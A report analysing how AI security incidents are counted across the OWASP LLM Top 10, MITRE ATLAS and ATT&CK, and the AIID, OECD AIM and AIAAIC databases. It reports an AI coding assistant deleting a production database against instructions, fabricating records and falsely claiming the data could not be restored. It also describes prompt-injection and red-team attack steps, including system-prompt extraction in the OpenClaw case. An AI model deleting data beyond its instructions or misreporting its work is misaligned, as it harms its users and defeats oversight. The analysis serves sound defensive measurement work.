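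OWASP itself gives some incidents several labels. Claw Times reports on an OWASP round-up of eight incidents, including one in which attackers used Anthropic's Claude to help break into Mexican government agencies. The attack exposed about 150 gigabytes of tax and voter data. OWASP gave it at least three labels, including excessive agency and disclosure from the LLM list and tool misuse from the agentic list. Full counting across the two lists would record this breach at least three times, twice for much the same problem. The disclosure label is also debatable, because Coker describes that entry as covering LLM-based systems that expose data, whereas these attackers used an LLM to get at data held elsewhere.

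A case without an attacker can fit several entries too. In 2025 a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions to change nothing. It also fabricated thousands of records and wrongly reported that nobody could restore the data. The deletion fits excessive agency and the false report fits misinformation. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) reports OWASP's point that an attacker could have exploited the same permissions through prompt injection. A deletion caused that way would also fit excessive agency, so a count with one label per incident might not distinguish the accident from the attack.

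### How OWASP combined the vote with the records

Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM list, described the method to ReversingLabs. The project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, then built classifiers to assign each record to a category. The classifiers could sort 6,639 records, and the rest had too little detail to classify.

ReversingLabs, Respan and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) all describe the method, but none names the databases, gives the classifiers' error rates or says whether one record could have several labels. The labelling rule alone could move prompt injection far up or down the list, as it did in the invented example, where the count was 10 or 60 depending on the rule.

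OWASP (2026) calls the records "real-world AI security incidents", including some vulnerability records, like EchoLeak's, that describe flaws with no known victim. The corpus therefore mixes flaws with harmful events, and the order of the categories depends partly on how many records came from each kind of source. A corpus with more records from the harm database would probably contain more cases of misinformation, which seldom get a CVE identifier.

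Prompt injection was reported as missing the top ten, so at least ten other categories must have had more records, and the classifiers probably sorted records into at least 11 categories. If each record had only one label, prompt injection can have had at most about 600 of the 6,639 records, or 9 per cent, because with more it would have ranked above at least one of the ten.

The project leaders said the vote counts for more than the data because the list is a consensus product, and they didn't want one noisy year of data to override the practitioners. They gave the data a quarter of the weight, which is enough to move an entry by a tier when opinion and evidence are far apart, but not enough to reorder the whole list.

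Calculating the order at other weights would require the underlying scores, but the ranks and weights suggest that OWASP didn't simply average ranks. Prompt injection was first in the vote and at best eleventh by incidents, which would give it an average rank of at least 3.5 (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11). An entry that came second on both measures would average 2 and rank ahead of prompt injection. Disclosure is the most likely candidate, because it ranks second overall and Invicti reports that the vote and the data fully agreed on it. OWASP therefore probably combined scores of some kind, and prompt injection probably had a large lead in the vote.

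The lead it needed depends on the weight. If incidents have a weight of w, prompt injection stays ahead of a rival as long as:

lead in the vote × (1 − w) > deficit in incidents × w

At a weight of 25 per cent, its lead in the vote must be more than a third of its deficit in incidents. At 50 per cent, the lead must exceed the whole deficit. The scores in this table are invented, on a scale from 0 to 100.

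| Entry | Vote only | 25% incidents | 50% incidents | Incidents only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 100 | 76 | 52 | 4 |
| Disclosure | 64 | 71 | 78 | 92 |
| Misinformation | 20 | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Here, disclosure overtakes prompt injection once incidents have a weight of about 29 per cent, just above the weight that OWASP chose. With OWASP's real scores, prompt injection would lose first place at an incident weight somewhere between 25 and 100 per cent. If that weight is 30 per cent, first place depends on a fine judgement about how noisy the data are, but if it is 80 per cent, almost any reasonable weighting gives the same winner.

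In Gartner's undated online poll, *OWASP top 10 for LLMs*, participants chose the entries on the 2023 list that concerned them most for the immediate future. Of the 169 participants, 40 per cent chose insecure output handling and 13 per cent chose prompt injection, which put it seventh. The percentages add up to 178, so participants could evidently choose more than one entry. An informal poll is weak evidence about security experts in general, but this one suggests that the order of a list ranked by vote depends on who votes and on the wording of the question.

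Practitioners also have reasons to rank a risk above its incident count. In 2024, while the project was preparing the 2025 edition, malware.news published Wilson's explanation that a survey could pick up emerging risks missing from the data. A good forecast should sometimes differ from a count of past events. Voters can also consider severity, whereas a leaked email address and a leaked voter register each add one incident to a raw count.

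### The other moves

Superblocks' *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that eight entries changed rank, but the moves of just four explain all eight changes. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third, unbounded consumption from tenth to sixth and misinformation from ninth to seventh, while improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth. The other six entries are in the same order relative to each other as in 2025. Supply chain, for example, dropped from third to fourth only because excessive agency passed it.

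The four moves have different explanations. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* attributes the rise of unbounded consumption to practitioners, who now see the cost of runaway AI use on their invoices. Both the vote and the data supported excessive agency, and in OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls it the risk on which the two agree most clearly. Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that AI systems need more agency to find and repair their own flaws. He is objecting to the usual remedy of limiting agency, and his argument doesn't address how often excessive permissions lead to damage.

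Practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it came near the top by number of incidents, the widest gap between the two rankings. Respan writes that the data raised it several places, yet it finished only two places above its 2025 rank. The 2026 vote alone may therefore have put it tenth or off the list. Someone who compared only the 2025 and 2026 lists might conclude that practitioners had become more worried about misinformation, when they may have become less worried.

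Improper output handling fell furthest, although its definition widened. It now also covers hidden control codes sent to a programmer's terminal, as well as chat windows that automatically load links from a model's answer. Advait Patel, a security engineer interviewed by ReversingLabs, says it dropped because the risks above it became more urgent, "not because output handling got safe". The ranking can't show whether he is right, because an entry can fall in rank while the number of cases increases.

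All these year-on-year changes combine new opinions, new definitions and a new method. OWASP could isolate the effect of the method by publishing the 2026 vote as a separate ranking.

### Why does prompt injection have so few incidents?

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect". In its report, as quoted by Coker, it argues that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". On this view, companies spend heavily on filters, restricted permissions and testing, and the incidents they prevent leave no record. The number of recorded incidents would therefore be a poor measure of the danger.

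Such an effect is plausible even if models can still be fooled. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their methods faster than models are learning to detect them. But if a fooled model can't reach anything valuable, the attack does no harm and nobody has an incident to report. OWASP now recommends limiting models' access in this way.

The explanation is weak because it could account for a low count of almost anything that worries practitioners. Companies also work hard to prevent data leaks, yet disclosure ranks high in both the vote and the incident data. Perhaps leaks are easier to notice, or laws force more companies to report them. OWASP would still need evidence that defences against injection are unusually effective. Without it, no count could prove the voters wrong, because OWASP could take a high count as evidence that a risk is serious and a low count as evidence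 that people are fighting it.

The injections may instead be in the data under other names. According to Help Net Security, OWASP's June 2026 report on agents links prompt injection to six of the ten categories on the agentic list. Categories on the LLM list overlap in the same way. As Respan describes it, excessive agency covers damaging actions whatever caused the model to misbehave, so it includes an agent that deletes files on a stranger's instructions as well as one that deletes them by mistake.

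This could happen if the classifiers gave each record one label and favoured the consequence over the cause. It could also happen if the record never mentioned the cause, in which case a multi-label rule wouldn't help. A news report may describe only what leaked, and the company may not know how the attacker got in. Official labels can omit the cause even when the vulnerability report explains it, as with CVE-2024-25639, a prompt injection whose three CWE labels include none for prompt injection.

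Random labelling errors are a less likely explanation, because false alarms usually inflate the count of a rare category such as prompt injection. A count that is too low suggests either that the classifiers missed a large share of the real cases or that the sources didn't include those cases.

Exploits may be missing from public databases because of the databases' rules, even where companies' defences are weak. The three companies that paid for Guan's findings about their coding tools assigned no CVE, and editors of incident databases generally leave out demonstrations that hurt nobody.

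### What data would separate the explanations?

The easiest test would be to review a random sample of the 6,639 records. Reviewers could trace each case to its first cause where the evidence allows and record every category that fits. If many cases labelled as disclosure or excessive agency began with an injection, the current labels undercount prompt injection. A sample of 500 would estimate a share of 15 per cent to within about 3 percentage points, well above the 9 per cent ceiling for a single-label count. Reviewers would also have to count the other categories the same way before ranking prompt injection, since those counts would rise too.

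The category counts should include the 1,075 records that the classifiers couldn't sort. These are 14 per cent of the corpus, and it may be harder to find enough detail about an injection than about a leak. If all of them were injections and each of the other records had one label, prompt injection would have at least 1,075 of the 7,714 cases. At most six other categories could have more, so it would rank seventh or higher. This is unlikely, but it shows that leaving out vague records could affect the ranking.

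Testing the defence effect would require internal company data on how many injections attackers attempted, how many changed a model's behaviour and how many then did harm. If OWASP is right, companies with weak defences should suffer more successful injections than similar companies with strong ones. The comparison would have to allow for exposure, because a company with a hundred agents gives attackers more opportunities than a company with one chatbot. Bounty records would help to show what the databases exclude. If they contained many working injections with no public record, that would suggest the databases' scope rules keep them out, though vendors may have fixed some before any attacker found them.

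The explanations can all be partly true. A company might block most injections, a vendor might refuse a CVE for some of those that get through, and a classifier might file the rest under disclosure. How much each contributes to the low count matters, because only the first supports OWASP's view that the count reflects successful defence.

The public dataset *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* could provide a preliminary test. It has 7,725 entries, each of which can have several labels from the 2025 LLM list. Researchers could count the entries labeled as prompt injection, then check how many are also labeled as disclosure or excessive agency. If most are, allowing only one label per entry could remove most of the injections from the prompt injection count. The dataset's total is close to OWASP's 7,714, but that doesn't establish that the two collections are related. The dataset also includes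 research demonstrations, and software assigned some of its labels without human review, so it would be best to start with the entries that people reviewed.

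## Can the attack techniques in MITRE ATLAS be used to count incidents?

Someone who files an attack under a single OWASP category may have to choose between its cause and its consequence. MITRE ATLAS avoids that choice with separate entries for the steps of an attack. But one case can then have ten labels, so adding up the labels doesn't give the number of attacks.

### Tactics, techniques and case studies

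ATLAS draws on observed attacks and on realistic demonstrations by security groups, according to a MITRE fact sheet (2023). Its structure comes from ATT&CK, MITRE's older knowledge base of attacks on ordinary computers and networks.

| Part of ATLAS | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tactic | An attacker's goal at one stage of an attack | Credential access: stealing passwords and keys |
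| Technique | A method of reaching that goal | Prompt injection |
| Sub-technique | A more specific form of a technique | Indirect prompt injection |
| Mitigation | A defence | Having a person approve an AI agent's actions |
| Case study | One attack or demonstration, step by step | Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which users taught to be abusive in 2016 |

CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide for security analysts, counts 16 tactics in the May 2026 release. MITRE took 14 of them from ATT&CK and added two for AI: gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it.

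A technique can serve several goals, so MITRE may list it under more than one tactic. Attackers might fool an AI model to get into a system, avoid detection or cause damage, so "Evade AI Model" appears under all three tactics. Adding up the techniques listed under each tactic therefore counts some techniques more than once.

### Ten labels for one OpenClaw case

In February 2026, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of four cases involving the AI assistant OpenClaw. In one case, a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet. The copy of the ATLAS record in PromptRiskDB's *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution* has ten steps, including these six:

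| Tactic | What the researcher did or could have done |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Searched for control panels that anyone could reach |
| Credential access | Found keys to other services in the assistant's settings |
| Execution | Gave the assistant instructions through the panel |
| Discovery | Got the assistant to reveal its system prompt |
| Exfiltration | Could have copied private conversations |
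| Impact | Could have sent messages in the user's name |

The other four steps come under initial access, privilege escalation, defence evasion and, for a second time, credential access. The exfiltration and impact steps are hypothetical. An analyst counting ATLAS cases labelled as exfiltration would include this one, even though the researcher only pointed out that the theft was possible.

In another of the four cases, a researcher showed that one click on a malicious link could give an attacker control of the victim's computer. PromptRiskDB's *OpenClaw 1-Click Remote Code Execution* contains the ATLAS record of this case. The total for the two cases depends on the counting unit.

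| Counting unit | Open control panels | Malicious link |
|---|---|---|
| Case studies | 1 | 1 |
| Techniques | 10 | 9 |
| Tactics | 9 | 5 |
| Linked CVEs | 0 | 1 |

Together they add 19 technique labels to a database and two case studies. A count based on CVEs would include only the malicious link.

Researchers carried out the attacks in all four cases. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) nevertheless calls them "incidents" that reveal techniques "adversaries rely on". MITRE's report also recommends using the most frequent techniques to identify the likeliest vulnerabilities. Four demonstrations can show where several attack paths cross, and so where one defence might block them all. But they are weak evidence of what criminals do most often, since researchers tend to publish attacks that are new or striking.

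### Do more techniques mean a worse attack?

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined a much larger dataset of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. They labelled the activity with ATT&CK techniques, not ATLAS ones, but the same counting problem arises. They recorded 13,873 technique observations, or nearly 17 per account.

Lateral movement, in which an attacker goes from one computer on a network to another, shows how much the choice of denominator matters. It occurred in 54 accounts, or 6.5 per cent of the total, but made up only 0.7 per cent of the observations. Someone using the second figure to set priorities could dismiss it. But those 54 accounts had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and no other technique was as strong a sign of high risk. Part of that link may come from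 Anthropic's scoring, which seems to give lateral movement extra weight.

The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its risk score (0.27). The attacker with the maximum score used 30 techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more. That attacker stood out for using a system that let Anthropic's Claude carry out many stages of an espionage campaign on its own. ATT&CK had no entry for this kind of autonomous coordination, so Guru and colleagues could label only the campaign's individual steps.

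The number of labels an incident gets also depends on how detailed its report is. Anthropic chose these 832 accounts from a larger set of banned accounts because they had enough information to identify techniques. A harmless demonstration with a long technical write-up might get more labels than a serious breach with a two-paragraph public report.

### Feasible, demonstrated and realised

In September 2025, MITRE added a maturity level to each ATLAS technique to show how strong the evidence for its use is. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) define the three levels:

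- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in research or an academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a test or demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- **Realised:** an attacker has used it in a real incident.

Adding feasible, demonstrated and realised techniques together mixes what attackers have done with what they might do. Suppose a catalogue has 20 feasible, 50 demonstrated and 30 realised techniques (invented numbers). A headline about "100 techniques used to attack AI" would be wrong about 70 of them. If attackers then used 15 of the demonstrated techniques for the first time, the number of realised techniques would rise by half, but the total would still be 100.

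The realised level is also a poor basis for counting incidents. A technique qualifies after one real attack, and further attacks don't change its level. Because the level describes the technique, it can't show whether a particular case was a real attack. MITRE's OpenClaw report marks the compromise of AI software in the supply chain as realised, but the matching OpenClaw case was a researcher's proof of concept. The technique is marked as realised because someone else had used it in an attack elsewhere.

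ATLAS case studies have the same mixture. CyberDefenders describes them all as "real attacks on real systems", but its guide opens with an exercise by Microsoft's own security team. An attack on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system caused more than $77 million in losses, yet it adds one to the total, the same as each OpenClaw demonstration.

### More entries, but not necessarily more attacks

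ATLAS grew by about half in eight months.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0.0 (September 2025) | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| 5.1.0 (November 2025) | 16 | 84 | – | 42 |
| 2026.05 (May 2026) | 16 | 101 | about 69 | 57 |

The September figures come from MITRE's release notes, and the November figures come from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. For May, AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an archived summary of MITRE's data file, confirms the counts of tactics and techniques, and CyberDefenders gives the other two counts. A later data file from MITRE (2026), version 2026.07, still lists 27 May as its modification date, so the matrix may not have changed much by July.

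The totals are easy to misread because some writers include sub-techniques and others don't. In August, EC-Council, a company that trains security staff, put the number of ATLAS techniques at 170, including sub-techniques. Version 5.0.0 had 112 counted the same way, so the increase is 52 per cent. Comparing the 170 with version 5.0.0's 66 techniques, which exclude sub-techniques, would give an increase of 158 per cent.

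Much of the growth reflects work on the catalogue. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project that began in 2024 with the backing of 16 companies and helped develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. The project also made it easier for outsiders to submit entries, and MITRE moved to monthly releases. These changes would have enlarged ATLAS even if the number of attacks had stayed the same.

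In the September 2025 release, MITRE added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, most of them for AI agents, but only one case study. It also renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" as "AI Agent Tool Invocation", so a search for the new name in older reports would find nothing and make the technique look new.

Attacks on AI may well have increased over the same period, but the size of the catalogue can't show it. A better measure would keep the list of techniques fixed, exclude demonstrations and count real attacks by the date they happened. Even then, ATLAS case studies would be an unreliable sample, because repeated attacks of a familiar kind teach defenders little and may never become case studies. MITRE asks people to report ongoing incidents to a separate database.

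### When one tactic became two

Until April 2026, ATT&CK had a tactic named "Defense Evasion", which covered both hiding from security tools and disabling them. It was the largest tactic in Guru and colleagues' data, and 84.4 per cent of the accounts had used it. On 28 April, version 19 of ATT&CK replaced it with two tactics, "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment" (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026).

Some techniques belong to both of the tactics that replaced Defense Evasion, according to Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026). One of them, Stealth, also kept Defense Evasion's identifier, TA0005. An analyst who charts Defense Evasion over time could therefore continue the chart in several ways, most of which would show a change that never happened.

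Suppose there were 100 observations of Defense Evasion in the year before the split, and the next year's attacks are identical. Under the new scheme, 60 observations fit only Stealth, 25 fit only Defense Impairment and 15 fit both.

| How the analyst continues the chart | Before | After | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the name "Defense Evasion" | 100 | 0 | −100% |
| Search for the identifier TA0005 | 100 | 75 | −25% |
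| Add the totals for the two new tactics | 100 | 115 | +15% |
| Count each observation in either tactic once | 100 | 100 | 0% |

The second row is probably the most dangerous, because a fall of a quarter looks like the result of better security, whereas a fall to zero would make most people check the release notes.

Individual techniques changed as well. Hermes Codex, a security blog, reports that MITRE merged "Impair Defenses" (T1562) into a new technique, T1685. More than half of the accounts that Anthropic studied had used T1562, so if the study were repeated under version 19, the technique would seem to have vanished. MITRE publishes a machine-readable list of changes, which helps with renumbered techniques. But when a category splits, someone may have to recheck the original evidence to decide where each observation belongs.

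ATLAS still had a Defense Evasion tactic in its May 2026 release, a month after ATT&CK dropped it. Anyone combining data from the two systems has to match it with two ATT&CK tactics, and a link that uses the old identifier would lead to only one of them, Stealth.

### Is copying a model a privacy attack?

NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, AI 100-2, classifies attacks by the attacker's objective. The 2025 edition lists four objectives: making a system unavailable, corrupting its results, extracting private information, and getting a generative model to help with something its developer forbids.

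ATLAS also includes goals, which it calls tactics, but a tactic is usually a step toward a further goal. Few attackers steal a password for its own sake. NIST's objectives are closer to the purpose of the whole attack, so the two systems can label the same attack quite differently.

CyberDefenders' guide describes a 2020 exercise in which Microsoft's security team sent questions to an internal model that allocated cloud resources and used the answers to build a copy. The team used the copy to find requests that the original would wrongly approve. NIST classifies copying a model this way as a privacy attack, even if nobody's personal data leaks. ATLAS has no privacy tactic, and the copying fits either exfiltration or preparation for an attack, depending on why the attacker wants the copy.

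NIST's taxonomy classes model theft as a privacy attack, so a count of "privacy attacks" could include stolen models that a reader might take for leaks of personal information. By contrast, ATLAS would use the same prompt injection technique for instructions hidden in an email, whether they made an assistant leak data, give false answers or stop working. NIST would separate these attacks by objective.

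### Failures without an attacker

ATLAS covers what adversaries do, so it excludes accidents, biased decisions and an agent's unprompted misbehaviour, however much harm they cause. Recent releases have added many entries about AI agents, but in May 2026 Cunningham and Dotter still described ATLAS as a knowledge base of adversaries' methods. The OpenClaw report, for example, includes the technique of destroying data through an agent's tools. That technique would apply if an attacker had tricked Replit's coding assistant into deleting a database, but it doesn't apply to the accidental deletion in 2025.

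Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, is closer to the boundary. It became a case study because users had coordinated to feed it abuse. If thousands of users had been rude to it independently, it might have learned much the same behaviour, but it would be harder to say who the adversary was.

ATLAS is also a poor source for counting attacks carried out with AI, such as the breach of Mexican government agencies, because its stated subject is attacks on AI systems. Version 20 of ATT&CK includes that breach as a "campaign", according to the October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026). One campaign can cover break-ins at several organisations, so adding ATT&CK campaigns to ATLAS case studies would again mix different counting units.

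## What counts as one incident in a public database?

Public incident databases cover the accidents and biased decisions that MITRE ATLAS leaves out, as well as deliberate misuse. The three best known are the AI Incident Database (AIID), the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) and the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository. All three rely mostly on published accounts, but their totals differ widely. In spring 2026, the AIID had 1,460 incidents while AIM had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*. The OECD put AIM's combined total at about 19,660 by 5 December. For AIAAIC, *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) gives 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024, when the AIID had 759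 incidents.

| | AIID | OECD AIM | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| What belongs | Alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part | Harm that an AI system led to (incidents) and events that could plausibly lead to it (hazards) | Incidents and controversies "driven by and relating to" AI, algorithms and automation |
| Main source | Articles and documents that contributors submit | An automated news feed | Public reports, including submissions |
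| Who or what merges reports | Human editors | Software | Its introduction gives no rule |

### How AIID editors decide

Anyone can submit a source to the AIID. In their October 2026 guide, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to check whether a specific event happened, whether they can identify an AI system, whether that system helped cause the event, whether harm or credible near harm followed, and whether the evidence is adequate. To judge whether the system helped cause the event, editors consider whether the same harm would probably have happened without the AI. A chatbot outage usually doesn't meet the harm requirement, even if thousands of users complain, unless it did real damage such as interrupting emergency care.

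Editors then search the existing records, because later coverage of a known event adds a report but not a new incident. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator opens an investigation three weeks later, the AIID has one incident with two reports. By May 2026 the database held 6,173 reports (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*), roughly four for every incident, although some concern issues rather than incidents.

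Repeated failures of one system are harder to count. A face-recognition system at a checkpoint might misidentify hundreds of travellers, and editors don't have time to write a record for each. They can treat a new event as a "variant" of a known incident if it involves the same system, similar causes and similar harm. The incident total therefore understates the number of repeated failures. If only some of the three conditions hold, editors normally create a new incident and link it to the old one.

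They may also create a new incident when classifying a report as a variant would hide something important, such as a different place or a different offender. In Incident 1690, a Kansas police lieutenant used Flock Safety's licence-plate readers to monitor his estranged wife. In Incident 1697, a California officer used the same company's system to track a woman he was seeing and her partners. These look like variants under the three conditions, but each has its own ID.

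The Kansas case also shows that a database can record an incident years after it happened. A local broadcaster reported the arrest in October 2022, and the case was among the newest entries on the AI Incident Database page *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* in September 2026. A chart of new IDs would count the case in 2026, but a chart of incident dates would add it to the 2022 total almost four years later. The highest ID on that page, 1697, isn't the total number of incidents, because editors retire the IDs of duplicates.

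Some events have no clear boundaries. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Outsiders could not tell exactly when the faulty part of the algorithm came into use. The harm has no obvious end date, since many children went into foster care. The AIID records the whole scandal as one incident, but editors could have justified recording one for each family.

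The amount of detail in news coverage also affects the count. Several crashes and near-crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance software have their own IDs because reporters described them separately. A single ID covers a US regulator's investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. Such reports often group crashes without enough technical detail to tell them apart. One Tesla record can represent a misread traffic light or more than a dozen fatal crashes.

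For disinformation, the current guide lets editors record both a campaign and a single event within it, if the event has its own date, victim or consequences. The same article may support both records. For example, the AIID has one incident for Russian disinformation in Latin America and another for a single deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. Having both records helps people find a particular case, but anyone who adds up the incident IDs counts the event twice, even though the editors have followed their rules.

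### How AIM's software decides

AIM has no editor who reads each story before it becomes a record. Since November 2024, OECD has used a series of automated steps:

1. Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups articles that seem to describe the same event. AIM takes the groups tagged with AI topics, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model discards groups that look irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
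3. The models classify each article separately, and the most common answer becomes the label for the whole event.
4. Another model writes the title, summary and other details from three of the articles.
5. Software finds the ten existing records with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

Because of the third step, whether AIM classifies an event as an incident or a hazard depends partly on which newspapers cover it. If one article describes an injury and two discuss only the danger, AIM records the event as a hazard and leaves it out of the incident count.

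AIM collects articles about an event for four days. In the robotaxi example, the regulator's investigation would begin more than two weeks after that window closed. The OECD acknowledges that articles published after the window are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". The fifth step may catch some of these duplicates, but a summary of a regulator's investigation may not closely resemble a summary of a blocked ambulance. Cases that go to court are probably the worst affected, since a death, a lawsuit and a settlement can make news months apart.

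The software also accepts stories that describe no particular event. One record combines research showing that smart glasses and AI models can solve most questions on the SAT, an American university entrance exam, with OECD's note that people have cheated this way. Another covers the warnings to investors in Anthropic's share prospectus. OECD also has a record, dated April 2026, of a Turkish company unveiling an AI-guided weapon, presumably listed as a hazard. A different company's armed naval drone got its own record a few days later.

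An automatically generated explanation in an OECD entry wrongly classifies an event as an incident because AI had prevented harm. The explanation adds "(or prevention of harm)" to the definition, a phrase the official version does not contain. One such error hardly affects a total of many thousands, but nobody has published an error rate that would show how common these errors are.

Until November 2024, the OECD used older machine-learning methods to select and classify events. It has been relabelling the earlier records with the new method, but in a chart made before that work is complete, differences between the periods before and after November 2024 may be partly due to the change in method.

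### Why is AIM's total so much larger?

Part of the gap comes from hazards. AIM's spring total of 14,530 incidents and hazards was ten times the AIID's 1,460 incidents, but the AIID files most hazards as issues rather than incidents. For incidents alone, the ratio was about six to one. Near misses narrow the gap slightly, because the AIID counts them as incidents while AIM would normally count them as hazards.

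The rest comes from some mixture of wider news coverage, duplicates and general stories. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* gives an idea of the mixture for one subject. It searched both databases for American cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching AIM records | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases in those AIM records | 1 | 3 |
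| Matching AIID records | 2 | 12 |
| Individual cases in those AIID records | 2 | 6 |

For 2025, AIM had 6.4 times as many matching records as the AIID, close to the ratio for all incidents. But after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, AIM had half as many individual cases as the AIID. The larger database was not the more complete one here, although the comparison is inexact because the AIID cases include suicidal thoughts and the researchers filtered the two databases differently.

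The trend is also misleading, because AIM's matching records rose almost tenfold in a year while the individual cases behind them rose from one to three.

AIM is not this repetitive throughout. Lawsuits over deaths attract months of coverage, so this subject probably produces more duplicates than most. Allmendinger and colleagues had 9,001 incidents after merging AIM, the AIID and AIAAIC and removing the duplicates they could identify. They could not have reached that number if only 3 in every 77 AIM records were separate cases.

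AIM's combined total also grew quickly, from about 14,636 at the end of April 2026 to about 19,660 in early December, an increase of 34 per cent, or 23 records a day. The OECD's description of the method gives two daily averages, around 10 and around 30, so the true figure lies between them. More harm, more news about AI and more duplicates could all have contributed, but the total doesn't show how much each did.

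### Twelve records and thousands of harms

A record count is a poor measure of the amount of harm, as the 12 AIID records for 2025 illustrate. Six describe individual people, three describe safety tests in which researchers got chatbots to give dangerous answers, and three are composite reports, which describe a pattern across many users or chatbots instead of one event.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* used a language model to estimate how many instances of harm each record contained. The total for 2025 was between 10,014 and 110,025, compared with two for 2024. Almost all of the 2025 total comes from two of the composite reports. One covers a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The other covers an assessment of chatbot characters apparently designed to promote suicide, self-harm and other harms.

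A person counting such incidents in the AIID for 2025 could therefore report 12, 6 or at least 10,014. The largest figure is the least reliable because OpenAI's statement concerned users who seemed to be at risk. A chatbot may have responded well to many of them, so the estimate may include people who needed help but were not harmed by a chatbot.

Even so, the real number is probably much higher. The same paper estimates that a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in about 4 million conversations in the United States in 2025. The estimate combines OpenAI's published rates of unsuitable answers with estimates of chatbot use, and it assumes that other companies' chatbots behaved like ChatGPT, which may be badly wrong. But even if it were ten times too high, there would still have been 400,000 such conversations, nearly all of them private and unknown to any journalist.

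The AIID's current guide would keep some of the 12 records out of the incident count. It has a presumption against counting harmless demonstrations, which applies to the safety tests as well as to EchoLeak, and it classifies statistics without identifiable events as issues rather than incidents. Applying both rules strictly would leave the six individual cases but remove the only records that give any sense of scale.

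Some harms can't be reduced to individual cases. In one AIID incident, YouTube's recommendation system reportedly showed more election-fraud content to people who already doubted the result. It is hard to name anyone whom a particular recommendation injured, and any damage was to public debate. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* calls such incidents perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare with others.

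### Are data-centre smog and copyright suits AI incidents?

Whether an event belongs in a database can be as contentious as where one incident ends and another begins. Agarwal and Nene object to three AIAAIC records, which cover smog from gas turbines at an xAI data centre, industrial waste from a Microsoft data centre, and a lawsuit accusing OpenAI and Microsoft of infringing copyright when training their models. Agarwal and Nene argue that no AI application caused the pollution, and that the lawsuit may not fit the OECD's definition of an incident.

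AIAAIC covers controversies "relating to" AI, and these records fit that description, even though a turbine pollutes in the same way whether it powers a language model or a bakery. The turbines may also fit the OECD's narrower definition, which includes environmental harm that the development or use of an AI system causes indirectly. The waste from Microsoft's site is more distantly connected to AI.

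The copyright suit has a stronger claim to be an incident than Agarwal and Nene suggest. The OECD's list of harms explicitly includes breaches of intellectual property law, and its definition covers the development of AI systems as well as their use. The better objection is that a lawsuit only alleges a breach. The AIID accepts allegations, but its editors would probably still reject all three records because its guide requires the AI system itself to have helped cause the harm. The guide warns against including an event just because someone collected data to train AI.

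These choices could matter more as companies build data centres. If pollution complaints increased, AIAAIC's count of environmental harm from AI might rise sharply while the AIID's stayed at zero for the same events. Neither count would be wrong, but only AIAAIC's would reflect the physical effects of running AI.

It is hard to check how much such differences affect the totals because the databases record different things. When Agarwal and Nene compared them, the AIID lacked AIAAIC's fields for the sector and technology involved, and AIAAIC lacked the AIID's field for the people harmed. AIAAIC also made its data on types of harm available only to paying members.

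### What goes missing before anyone chooses a category

An event has to get through six stages to become a record, and it can drop out at any of them. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* is the source of the stages below and mentions a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes. The details of how that case might go unrecorded are hypothetical.

| Stage | What has to happen | How the credit-scoring case could drop out |
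|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices the harm | Applicants see only that the bank has refused them a loan |
| Attribution | Someone connects it to AI | They blame a member of staff |
| Recording | Evidence exists and survives | The bank deletes the model's scores |
| Disclosure | The evidence reaches someone who reports it | No applicant can afford a lawyer, and no journalist hears of the case |
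| Capture | A database picks up the report | A local newspaper covers it in a language that no contributor reads |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | Editors see a statistical pattern without an identifiable event |

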